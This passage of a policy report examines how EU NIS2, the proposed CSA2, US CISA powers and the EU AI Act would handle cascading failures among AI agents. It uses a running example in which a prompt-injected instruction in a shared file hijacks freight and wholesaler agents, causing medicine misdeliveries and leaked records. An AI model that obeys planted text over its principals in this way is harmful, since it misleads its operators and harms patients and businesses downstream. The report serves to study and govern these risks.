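The two classes of entity differ most in what happens before a breach and when an entity refuses to comply.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | At any time, with random checks and regular audits | After evidence or information that the entity may be in breach |
| Binding instructions | To correct deficiencies, and on measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident | To correct deficiencies or breaches |
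| If an entity still fails to act by a set deadline | Temporary suspension of a certification or authorisation, and a temporary ban on its top managers | No equivalent power required |
| Highest fine, which national law must set at no less than | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The binding instruction is the most useful of these powers in a cascade. An authority could tell an essential entity, such as a large hospital, to cut its ordering agent off from a shared file as a measure needed to remedy an incident. Authorities normally have to share their preliminary findings with the entity and give it time to reply, but they can skip this step when the delay would hinder an urgent response. With an important entity, the authority would have to argue that the connection was itself a security deficiency,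 which is harder when nobody yet understands what happened.

Suspension and fines come later and target the company's conduct. A fine makes careless deployment of agents more expensive but does not stop an agent that is already sending false orders. Suspending a hospital's authorisation could do more harm than the agent, and public administration bodies are exempt from suspension.

Each order also goes to one entity in one jurisdiction. If the wholesaler's agent and the host of the shared file are in different countries, the authorities have to ask each other for help under Article 37. No authority can use NIS2 to give orders to an organisation outside the directive's scope, even if the cascade began there.

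### Could the EU assess an agent tool as a critical product?

Article 22 covers products and services whatever kind of company makes them, including companies outside the Directive's scope. The Commission first identifies a critical ICT service, system or product after consulting ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Cooperation Group, which consists of member states, the Commission and ENISA. The Cooperation Group may then assess its supply chain, considering technical risks and, where relevant, non-technical risks such as a foreign government's influence over the supplier.

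Three things that many AI agents share might qualify as ICT products or services under NIS2, which takes its definitions of those terms from the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The Act defines an ICT product as any element of a network or information system, and an ICT service as one that mainly transmits, stores, retrieves or processes information through such systems. An agent framework, the software kit with which developers build agents, fits the definition of a product. A tool registry, which is a public collection from which agents take tools, fits the definition of a service. So does a model interface, the connection through which a company's software sends requests to a model run by its developer.

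"Critical" is the harder term to apply, and NIS2 doesn't define it. The Commission would presumably have to show that many essential services depend on the framework or registry. That may be difficult, because the Australian firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect their agents deliberately.

If the Commission succeeded, the direct effect would be modest. Article 21 requires essential and important entities to take the assessment's results into account when they decide how to secure their supply chains. An authority could check whether a hospital had done so and, if not, order it to correct its measures. The assessors might recommend, for example, that an organisation approve each tool separately and block any later version until somebody has reviewed it, which would address the risk of a tool changing its behaviour after approval.

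The maker of the tool would have no new duties unless the directive already covered it. Article 22 gives the Cooperation Group no power to demand documents from the maker or to ban its product. The assessment might also be little help in choosing a supplier, since every model in CAISI's contest proved vulnerable. It would be more useful as advice on how to limit what any agent may do.

In a similar exercise in 2020, the EU issued a voluntary "toolbox" of recommendations on the security of 5G networks, including caution towards certain suppliers. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2*, by most accounts fewer than half of member states acted on them, though some may have judged their risks differently. An assessment under Article 22 would have more force than the toolbox because companies have a legal duty to consider it, but a company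 could still keep its supplier after considering it.

### The proposals of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to amend NIS2 and to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act with a new regulation, the Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2). The NIS2 amendments are in the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as COM(2026) 13, and are mainly meant to simplify compliance.

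The introduction mentions AI once, as a technology that state-backed attackers use to increase the scale of their attacks. The recitals and articles do not mention AI providers or AI agents. They would extend the rules to providers of the EU's digital identity wallets and operators of undersea data cables, so the Commission was willing to cover new kinds of infrastructure.

Several of the amendments would nevertheless affect a cascade among agents. Companies in a new "small mid-cap" category, which broadly extends to 750 staff, would normally be classed as important rather than essential entities, even in Annex I sectors. This would move some companies that are now essential to the lighter regime, and authorities would lose the explicit power to instruct them on measures to prevent or remedy an incident.

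The Commission can already adopt rules under Article 21 that specify security measures in detail. Another amendment would stop member states from adding technical requirements of their own for the entities those rules cover. The Commission could use such rules to set one standard for securing agents across the EU. But if its rules left agents out, a member state that wanted to require more of its cloud providers would have to wait for the Commission to change them.

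The Commission also plans guidelines on what entities may ask of their suppliers. Many entities have responded to Article 21 by sending suppliers long questionnaires, each in a different format, and the Commission wants to stop them from passing their obligations on to companies outside the directive. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, raised a similar concern about CSA2, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*. Small suppliers have a good case against the paperwork, but supplier contracts are currently the main way NIS2 reaches a company like the freight firm. Narrower questions could leave its agent unexamined unless the guidelines specify what to ask about agents.

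The amendment most useful for addressing common exposure would give ENISA the new task of analysing cross-border risks each year and let it recommend joint inspections of particular entities. ENISA's method could consider whether an entity depends on a concentrated supply chain or whether others depend on it. ENISA might identify a framework used by hundreds of hospitals this way, but it would be studying essential and important entities, so it would learn about the framework's maker only through its customers.

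CSA2 would go further by turning some supply chain assessments into binding restrictions. Under the Commission's original proposal, according to Mondaq, the EU would assess ICT supply chains in critical sectors and identify "key ICT assets" in them. The Commission could also designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and list suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. NIS2 entities could then have to stop using those suppliers' components in key assets and phase out the ones already there. GRIP, a compliance news service, also describes the framework as applying to the critical sectors in NIS2.

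These categories apply to technology in general, and neither account singles out AI providers or agents, though both are summaries and the regulation itself might mention them. If the EU treated a model interface as a key ICT asset, a restriction could reach a model developer that has no duties under NIS2. But CSA2's restrictions depend on who controls a supplier. A Chinese developer with sound security could lose customers, while an American one whose models were easier to hijack would be unaffected. Prompt injection can happen without hostile control of the supplier, so CSA2 would address only a small part of the risk of cascades.

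Neither proposal was law by early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that governments supported a stronger ENISA but wanted clearer methods for identifying key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several asked the Council's lawyers to check the legal basis. Work on the NIS2 amendments was due to begin at the end of May. The amendments refer to articles of CSA2, so lawmakers are unlikely to adopt them before CSA2.

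In late November, member states dropped the power to designate whole countries (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). The EU could still exclude individual suppliers. It would also examine non-technical risks from other countries when assessing each sector (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *ΕΕ*, 2026). In September, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (pv magazine, 2026) described a draft report from the European Parliament's industry committee that also favoured targeting individual suppliers. Once approved, CSA2 would apply immediately and member states would have a year to put the NIS2 changes into national law, according to the National Law Review.

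A separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, would change how companies report incidents. The Commission proposed a single EU portal, run by ENISA, for reports under several laws. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that they prefer an entry point in each country, with an EU-level information point that ENISA would maintain. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament also has a position. A single portal would make it easier to notice when a hospital in one country and a wholesaler in another report the same false rule, whereas with national entry points somebody would have to compare the reports.

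The Commission seems to regard the safety of AI models as a matter for the AI Act rather than NIS2. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, said after a meeting of EU telecoms ministers that the AI Act bars providers from continuing to develop, sell or use their most advanced models if the systemic risk is unacceptable. That gives the Commission power over developers that NIS2 does not list, but the rule applies to models and does not address how hospitals and wholesalers connect their agents.

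The Commission must review NIS2 by 17 October 2027, including whether it covers the right sectors and sizes of company, and propose new legislation where necessary. The Commission could use the review to consider adding tool registries and model developers to the entities the directive lists.

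## How CISA's critical infrastructure remit deals with cascading failure

NIS2 places duties on companies and lets national authorities enforce them, whereas US federal law places most of the duties on CISA itself. Congress created the agency in November 2018 by renaming part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Under the U.S. Code (2019), CISA coordinates a national effort to protect critical infrastructure, assesses vulnerabilities, recommends protective measures and gives owners technical help "upon request". An American wholesaler whose agent had begun to follow a false delivery rule would therefore have to ask CISA for technical help.

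CISA's tasks cover both ways in which many organisations can fail together, through common exposure and through cascades. It has to identify other organisations that may be at risk from the same or a similar vulnerability. It also has to assess risks to a whole sector or region, "including potential cascading effects", and work out how to reduce them. CISA would therefore not need a new mandate from Congress to study cascades among AI agents. Acting on the results would be harder, because the 2018 act gave it no new regulatory or enforcement powers. Its main scheme for regulating private companies covered chemical plants at risk of terrorist attack, and Congress let the scheme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

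CISA protects critical infrastructure, under a definition that Congress adopted in 2001. The U.S. Code defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is much broader than the ESRB's concern with finance, but the harm has to be national in scale. The wording also fits systems that stop working more easily than systems that keep running but do the wrong thing, as a hijacked agent usually does.

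The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology. Each has a lead federal department or agency that knows the industry, and CISA leads eight of the sectors (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). In the freight example, the Department of Health and Human Services would lead for the hospitals, while DHS and the Department of Transportation share responsibility for the freight company, and CISA would have to combine what they knew.

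### From lists of assets to critical functions

For years after the attacks of September 2001, DHS tried to protect critical infrastructure by listing it. In 2006 the department's inspector general examined a national database of about 77,000 assets and found that it included a petting zoo. A more basic problem is that even a good list of power stations and bridges doesn't show what depends on them.

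CISA published 55 National Critical Functions in April 2019. *National Critical Functions* (2019) defines them as functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the national interests named in the 2001 definition. They fall into four groups (connect, distribute, manage and supply) and include "Distribute Electricity", "Provide Internet Routing, Access, and Connection Services" and "Maintain Supply Chains". CISA (2019) explained that its older programmes had looked at assets and organisations rather than systems and functions, and that the change would help it deal with risks that cross sectors.

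The definition of National Critical Functions fits AI agents better than the statutory definition of critical infrastructure because it covers "corruption" and "dysfunction". If an agent sends medicines to the wrong depots, no asset has been destroyed and no computer is down, but the function of supplying hospitals is failing. The functions definition guides what CISA studies but has no legal force of its own, so a company gains no duties just because its work belongs to one of the 55 functions.

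CISA finds dependencies by dividing each National Critical Function into smaller functions, then identifying the systems, networks, assets and components that carry these out and what each of them needs from elsewhere. CISA's *Decompositions of National Critical Functions* (2023) contrasts this with earlier work that managed risk asset by asset and did not identify cascading impacts. A failure in one function can spread to another that needs its output. For example, distributing electricity requires communications networks, which themselves require electricity. A failure in a shared component can also affect every function that relies on it.

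CISA's map of dependencies is the closest it comes to a theory of contagion. In it, a failure spreads because somebody downstream needed what the failed function supplied. Unlike the ESRB's model, it has no threshold at which an incident becomes a crisis and no account of how fear spreads. It also has no reproduction number, so it can't show whether an outbreak among agents would die out or grow.

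The 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline shows both the strength and the weakness of CISA's focus on functions. Criminals infected the company's business network with ransomware, and the company stopped the pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, as a precaution. The pipeline itself was undamaged, so the problem shows up only when the function is examined, because fuel had stopped moving. But drivers who feared a shortage then bought so much petrol that many stations ran dry. The ESRB's confidence channel predicts that kind of panic buying, while a breakdown of a function into systems and components doesn't.

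It is less clear how much CISA uses the framework. Bob Kolasky, who then ran its National Risk Management Center, wrote in a December 2021 memo quoted by Federal News Network that the 55 functions let the agency identify and prioritise systemic risk. A few months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that most of the officials and companies it interviewed were uninvolved with the framework, unaware of it or unclear about its goals. CISA can study dependencies even if companies ignore the framework, but it needs their information to map those dependencies accurately.

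### A cascade through one function

Suppose the freight example happened in the United States, and take "Maintain Supply Chains" as the function. For medicines, this function could be broken down into ordering, storage, delivery planning and transport. The false rule starts in a document that a customer sends to the freight company, whose own work belongs to another function, "Transport Cargo and Passengers by Road". The rule then enters delivery planning through the shared file.

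From here the function is corrupted, although every part of it appears healthy. The warehouse is full, the lorries are running and the computers are on. The wholesaler's agent sends deliveries to the wrong depots, hospital pharmacies run down their stocks, and the shortage reaches a third function, the provision of medical care. Hospitals that notice late deliveries may order extra from other wholesalers. Those wholesalers then run short too, which affects hospitals whose agents never received the false rule. The extra ordering and the shortages it causes don't involve AI, so isolating every agent would not reverse them.

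Two hospitals without a drug would not have a debilitating effect on the country, but the same rule at a much larger wholesaler might, because three companies distribute most of the medicines sold in the United States. The function approach works well for finding such concentrations before anything goes wrong.

It is much worse at finding the route a failure takes. Analysts could predict from the breakdown that hospitals suffer when a wholesaler's planning fails, but they would be unlikely to know that an agent reads a customer's file every morning and treats what it finds there as a rule. Reid and colleagues warned that a company can join a network of agents without noticing, in which case it couldn't tell CISA about the connection. Agents' connections can also change much faster than the dependency between electricity and telephones, which lasts for decades, because an employee can connect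 an agent to a new tool in an afternoon.

### Naming the companies that matter most

The functions describe what the country cannot do without, but they don't identify the companies whose failure would stop them. The federal government has tried several times to identify those companies.

Section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013, required DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could cause catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS informed the owners confidentially and used the list to decide whom to help first. Being listed gave companies no new security duties. The order also barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. On a plain reading, this would keep a popular agent framework off the list no matter how many power companies and hospitals used it.

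The White House's National Security Memorandum 22 (2024) requires risk assessments to consider dependencies within and between sectors, along with cascading effects. It defines "systemically important entities" as organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm of national significance, and it directs CISA to keep a non-public list of them. This definition is closer to the idea of a security cascade than anything in NIS2, but it covers only organisations that control critical infrastructure. An AI developer or the host of a tool registry would have to meet that condition to be covered.

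The memorandum's future is uncertain. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policies, including this one, and called for a National Risk Register. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the agency plans to support that register. Lawyers still cite the memorandum for the list of 16 sectors. Because the list of systemically important entities is secret, outsiders cannot tell how actively CISA maintains the list.

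Legislation could have attached duties to these designations. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on cyber strategy, recommended that the most important operators receive special government support in return for meeting higher security standards. A House bill in 2021 would have allowed CISA to designate such operators, but Congress never passed it. In 2022 the House included a similar proposal, by Representative Jim Langevin, in its annual defence bill. Banks and other industries objected, partly because they already answered to their own regulators, and the final law omitted the proposal.

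The objection about overlapping regulators is fair for banks but weaker for companies that run agents for many others, since most of those companies have no security regulator.

### What CISA can compel

CISA's strongest powers are over the federal government. It can issue directives that civilian federal agencies must follow, though they do not apply to the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. In December 2020, attackers were found to have hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, and CISA ordered the agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately. A cascade among AI agents would call for this kind of order, because it cuts many organisations off from one compromised supplier on the same day. CISA could use the same power to make civilian agencies remove a poisoned tool from their AI agents, but it could not give that order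 to a hospital or a wholesaler.

For everyone else, a directive is advice. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert published on 30 November, recommends that all organisations use one of these directives to decide which security updates to install first. CISA also publishes warnings, as it did when a self-spreading worm hit the npm software registry in 2025.

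CISA has had a narrow power to issue subpoenas since 2021. Its staff can often see that an internet-connected device has a dangerous flaw without knowing who owns it. If the device appears to belong to critical infrastructure, CISA can require an internet provider, for example, to identify the customer so that CISA can warn them, though the owner can ignore the warning. The power would be of little use against prompt injection, which leaves no flaw that an internet scan could detect, but it might help CISA trace the owner of an exposed server that hosts agent tools.

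The largest change will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA once a final rule takes effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concern after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government depended on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

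CISA proposed its CIRCIA cyber reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline to finish it. A DHS shutdown disrupted the schedule further, and CISA missed a later target of September 2026. The rule went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Lawyers in the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expect it to take effect in early 2027. Until then, a US company not covered by another reporting regime does not have to report a hijacked agent.

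The proposed rule would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They would update their reports as they learned more. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, generally companies in the 16 sectors that are not small businesses, along with some that are. A report to another federal agency could count if that agency has an agreement with CISA. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements.

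This perimeter works better for cascades than that of NIS2. It doesn't limit the transport sector to a short list of company types, so a large enough freight company would probably have to report. So would a large AI developer that counts as part of the information technology sector. The proposal also treats a significant compromise through a third party as one sign that an incident is substantial, which suits failures that spread between companies.

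The US reporting deadline is less well suited to cascading failures. The EU requires an early warning within 24 hours, but under the US rule the wholesaler's agent could read the false instruction on three more mornings before the wholesaler had to report the incident.

If a company fails to report, CISA may ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court. These steps help CISA get information, but they don't let it order a company to correct its security or disconnect an agent, which a European authority may do with an essential entity. CISA would have to persuade the company or ask a regulator with power over that industry to act.

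There is little evidence that voluntary cooperation produces results at national scale, though companies may share more with an agency that cannot punish them. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA and its predecessors could not provide reliable data on whether their partnerships lead companies to invest in national resilience and not only in their own. This gap in the evidence matters more for cascades than for ordinary attacks, because the company that pays to secure an agent may not be the one that would suffer if it were hijacked.

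### Fewer people and less money

CISA works by persuasion, so it depends heavily on its staff, and it lost about a third of them in the first year of the second Trump administration. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk* attributes the losses to job cuts and to people who left during a 76-day DHS shutdown. The administration then changed course, and in June 2026 CISA began recruiting 329 people. Later that month, the homeland security secretary promised to fill about 600 jobs. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to Smalley's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026).

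CISA had about $2.9 billion for fiscal 2025, and the administration proposed cutting this by nearly $500 million for 2026. Senators have since proposed about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027, along with protection for staffing levels, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Their proposal, released on 12 November, would still give CISA less than it had in 2025, although the agency is about to receive incident reports from a very large number of companies.

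CISA also has no permanent head. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that the legal limit on his time in the role was running out in early November with no nominee in sight. Shortages like these leave CISA's legal mandate intact but make it less likely that anyone will update the dependency maps for a technology that changes every few months.

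### What CISA has said about AI agents

In 2025 most of CISA's advice concerned AI in general. It promoted a playbook on how companies and governments can share information about threats to AI systems. It also issued guidance with allied agencies on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

AI agents received their own guidance on 1 May 2026, when CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the 30-page document contains more than 100 recommendations. The guidance warns that the constant flow of information between AI and other systems raises the risk of cascading failures across connected components. It also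 covers prompt injection through outside data and tools. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, lists the five types of risk in the guidance: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, structural risks and unclear accountability.

CISA goes further than the ESRB did in its 2026 warning, which hardly considered what might happen among a bank's own agents. The guidance asks organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to limit what each agent can reach. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". These measures should make a hijacked agent less likely to pass on an attack and reduce the harm it does itself. But each organisation that follows the advice secures only its own agents.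 A company has little reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit its customers' customers, and CISA cannot require it to.

In October, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology followed this with ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

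The November alert instead concerns agents used by attackers. CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. It found that the agents let attackers target more organisations faster but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit. It therefore gives the familiar advice to install updates quickly, limit access and take systems off the internet where possible. Limiting access would also help against hijacked agents, but installing updates would not stop an agent from obeying text in a shared file.

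CISA's five-year strategy, published in October, gives the agency a leading role in securing new technologies, including "superintelligence", according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). Andersen has described three areas of AI security work: protecting the models, using AI in defence, and helping organisations understand the risks to their data and governance. None of these areas is specifically about attacks that pass between different companies' agents, though such attacks could fall under the first or the third.

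### Proposals to make AI critical infrastructure

In an August 2026 report, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the federal government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote it, argue that AI depends on a handful of foundation models and that other sectors increasingly depend on AI. Johnson quotes them as saying that "a single attack on the AI stack could cascade across multiple sectors at once". Their argument is mainly about common exposure, in which the harm starts at a shared supplier.

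The proposed AI sector would cover organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It would include model developers, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models at scale. Companies that host agents for others would probably qualify, and a large tool registry might. The freight company and the wholesaler would not qualify, since AI is not their primary purpose, but both already belong to other sectors.

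Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, such as threat intelligence and incident response, often for free. It would not by itself allow CISA to set security standards for them. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to be covered one day, either in a new sector or in existing ones such as information technology. He also predicted that departments would fight over which one should lead.

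Auburn (2025), in a policy brief, argues that the government has stretched the term "critical infrastructure" over thirty years until it no longer helps to set priorities. Cloud computing and space companies have also asked for the designation, which gives the objection some support. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, sees the AI industry's lobbying for designation as a way to gain funding and to exchange more information about US citizens with federal law enforcement. This concern matters for cascading failures because information sharing is what CISA would need most during one.

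Members of Congress have proposed a middle course for another industry. A bill introduced in September 2026 would direct DHS to protect biotechnology as critical infrastructure "without adding a new sector", according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). DHS would identify the companies concerned, tell them which existing sectors they fall under and bring them into those sectors' councils. The same approach could cover agent platforms and tool registries without a fight over a seventeenth sector. CISA would then know whom to contact when a malicious tool began to spread, though the registry could still decline to remove it.

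## Four answers to who should be responsible

Governments could respond to the gaps in the three mandates by relying on existing cyber law, extending it to companies it now misses, regulating failures that spread between agents under AI law, or writing a separate mandate for networks of agents. Officials and scholars have mostly taken positions on related questions, such as attackers who use AI or banks that depend on one supplier, so parts of the case for each answer are reconstructions.

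### Leave the task with existing cyber mandates

The case for leaving the law unchanged starts from the fact that an agent is software. It runs on a company's or cloud provider's computers, holds accounts and handles data, and cyber law protects all of these whatever kind of program is involved. If the wholesaler's agent sends customer records to an outside address, the records are no longer confidential, whether the attacker stole a password or planted an instruction in a document.

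A new authority would also complicate the first hours of an incident. A hospital that notices strange orders can't yet tell whether the cause is a hijacked agent, a stolen key or an ordinary bug. If agent incidents went to one authority and other cyber incidents to another, the hospital would have to identify the cause before it knew whom to call, or report to both. The two authorities would compete for the same specialists while CISA is still trying to replace those it lost.

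This argument is a reconstruction, but several public bodies lean towards it. In its 2026 warning, the ESRB told supervisors to deal with frontier models within their existing mandates. CISA found that AI agents let attackers reach more organisations without changing their methods, and it gave the usual advice. According to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, the new task force will review how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and recommend improvements under existing legal frameworks.

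A data protection case supports the claim that existing rules can hold an agent's owner responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler could not excuse the leak of customer records by blaming its agent.

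Holding somebody responsible afterwards is easier than preventing the failure. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a company can foresee and control the risks of its activities, and that a company that uses agents often can't. A supplier may not disclose a risk it knows about, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' products interact, and appear only when the customer uses them. In the freight example, the file service and both agents work as their makers intended, and the danger comes from connecting them.

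Strict duties also tend to soften in practice. A company that followed its regulator's guidance may only have to fix the problem for the future. Reed and colleagues conclude that seemingly absolute duties end up closer to due diligence. A freight company could take every reasonable precaution, satisfy its regulator and still pass on a malicious instruction.

Existing arrangements also need upkeep. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted on 13 November that the US law supporting the sharing of cyber threat information would expire the following month. CISA depends on voluntary cooperation, so a lapse could weaken its response to a cascade even if its mandate did not change.

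### Extend the mandates to agent platforms and registries

Supporters of extension can accept most of this argument and still think the law covers too few companies. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover the companies that supply AI, because they now hold much of the knowledge and control that regulators expect the company using it to have. The company using the agent would keep the main responsibility, while developers and the firms that adapt their models for particular uses would answer for the risks they helped create. Microsoft funded the research, although this conclusion would put new duties on companies like Microsoft.

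In the EU, legislators could add agent platforms and tool registries to the types of entity that NIS2 lists. They would probably also have to waive the size rule, since a registry with ten employees could serve thousands of companies. NIS2 already waives it for top-level domain registries, which are in a similar position. Assessing a widely used tool under Article 22 would need no new legislation, but it would put no duties on the tool's maker.

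In the United States, CISA could add the operation of AI agents to its National Critical Functions, which would commit it to studying what depends on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants to go further and make AI a critical infrastructure sector. Either change would help CISA find the companies that matter in a cascade of failures, but CISA would still lack the power to give them orders.

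The best precedent for extending existing mandates comes from finance. In 2022 the ESRB assessed whether authorities could deal with a systemic cyber crisis using their existing macroprudential framework. It concluded that their mandate and tools "need to be expanded to include cyber resilience" (announcement reproduced in Disruption Banking's *ESRB recommends establishing a systemic cyber incident coordination framework*). Authorities would run cyber stress tests, set limits on acceptable disruption, and identify the firms, including outside suppliers, on which the rest of the financial system depends.

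A health ministry could apply the same method to agents. It could test whether hospitals can still order medicines after disconnecting their ordering agents, and find out which registries and file hosts those agents rely on. It would then know before an incident which connections it could safely ask hospitals to cut.

However, the ESRB wanted new tools for cyber incidents because they could threaten the stability of the financial system, which financial authorities already existed to protect. The precedent therefore fits a cascade that reaches banks or hospitals, but not one that costs ten thousand small firms a modest sum each.

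The UK is extending its financial rules in a similar way. Reed and colleagues expected it to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests designed for AI. Reed and colleagues argue that these tests are necessary because existing macroprudential tools "focus on human failure, not failures arising from emergent inter-agent interactions".

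This exaggerates the difference between people and agents. Depositors can run on a bank without agreeing to, although Reed and colleagues also write that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. The ESRB's confidence channel describes how the fear behind such runs spreads. A trading halt also works whether people or programs are selling. Reed and colleagues argue more convincingly that agents trained on overlapping data may settle on the same strategy faster than people do, and the language models in the trading experiment reacted much alike.

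Extending NIS2 to more companies could also leave authorities with less information. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against a company, while a company that keeps few records can plausibly claim ignorance. An agent platform that faced NIS2 fines for the first time might decide to record less of what its agents send each other. Legislators could prevent this by including a logging requirement in the extension.

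Reed and colleagues also doubt that supervisors can learn much from individual failures, because an agent that made a mistake once may act differently the next time. But some hijacking attacks in CAISI's contest worked on many models, so an authority that had studied one attack could warn other companies about similar ones.

### Put the task in AI law

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission powers over systemic risk from AI models. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

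This definition covers interests much broader than financial stability, and its reference to propagation seems to fit cascades. One of the Act's recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, mentions the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or field of activity.

The value chain, however, runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that adapt it, to those that use it. A flaw in the model travels down this chain to every customer, which is common exposure. The false delivery rule travels sideways, from one user's agent to another's, and the two agents may run on models from different developers. A lawyer could argue that the definition covers sideways spread as well. But the definition also ties the risk to a model's advanced capabilities, and the freight company's agent needed only the ability to read a document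 and write to a file.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
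- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. It lists four systemic risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cascades among hijacked agents are not on the list, but the code treats a model's access to tools and other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, along with a tendency to collude or fail to coordinate with other systems. Its examples of safety measures include techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as specialised communication protocols and ways to identify models.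 A developer that follows the code therefore has reason to study how its model behaves among other agents, but has considerable freedom over what to do.

The argument for relying on developers can go further than the code does, because a developer may be able to see patterns that no single customer can. If a thousand customers' agents read documents containing the same hidden instruction, the freight company sees one odd document, but the developer could notice the pattern and change its model or filters for all of them. This argument is a reconstruction, and it assumes that the agents send their requests to the developer's own servers, since a developer would see nothing if customers ran its model on their own computers.

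The AI Act also applies to developers based outside the EU once they place a model on the EU market or people in the EU use its output, as the ESRB noted in its July 2026 report. The ESRB called the Act's interpretation and enforcement "possible avenues to address some of the concerns" in the report. Those concerns were mainly about attackers who use frontier models and Europe's dependence on foreign developers, so the report gives limited support for using the Act against cascades. The ESRB also found that no single framework seemed sufficient if these risks materialised together.

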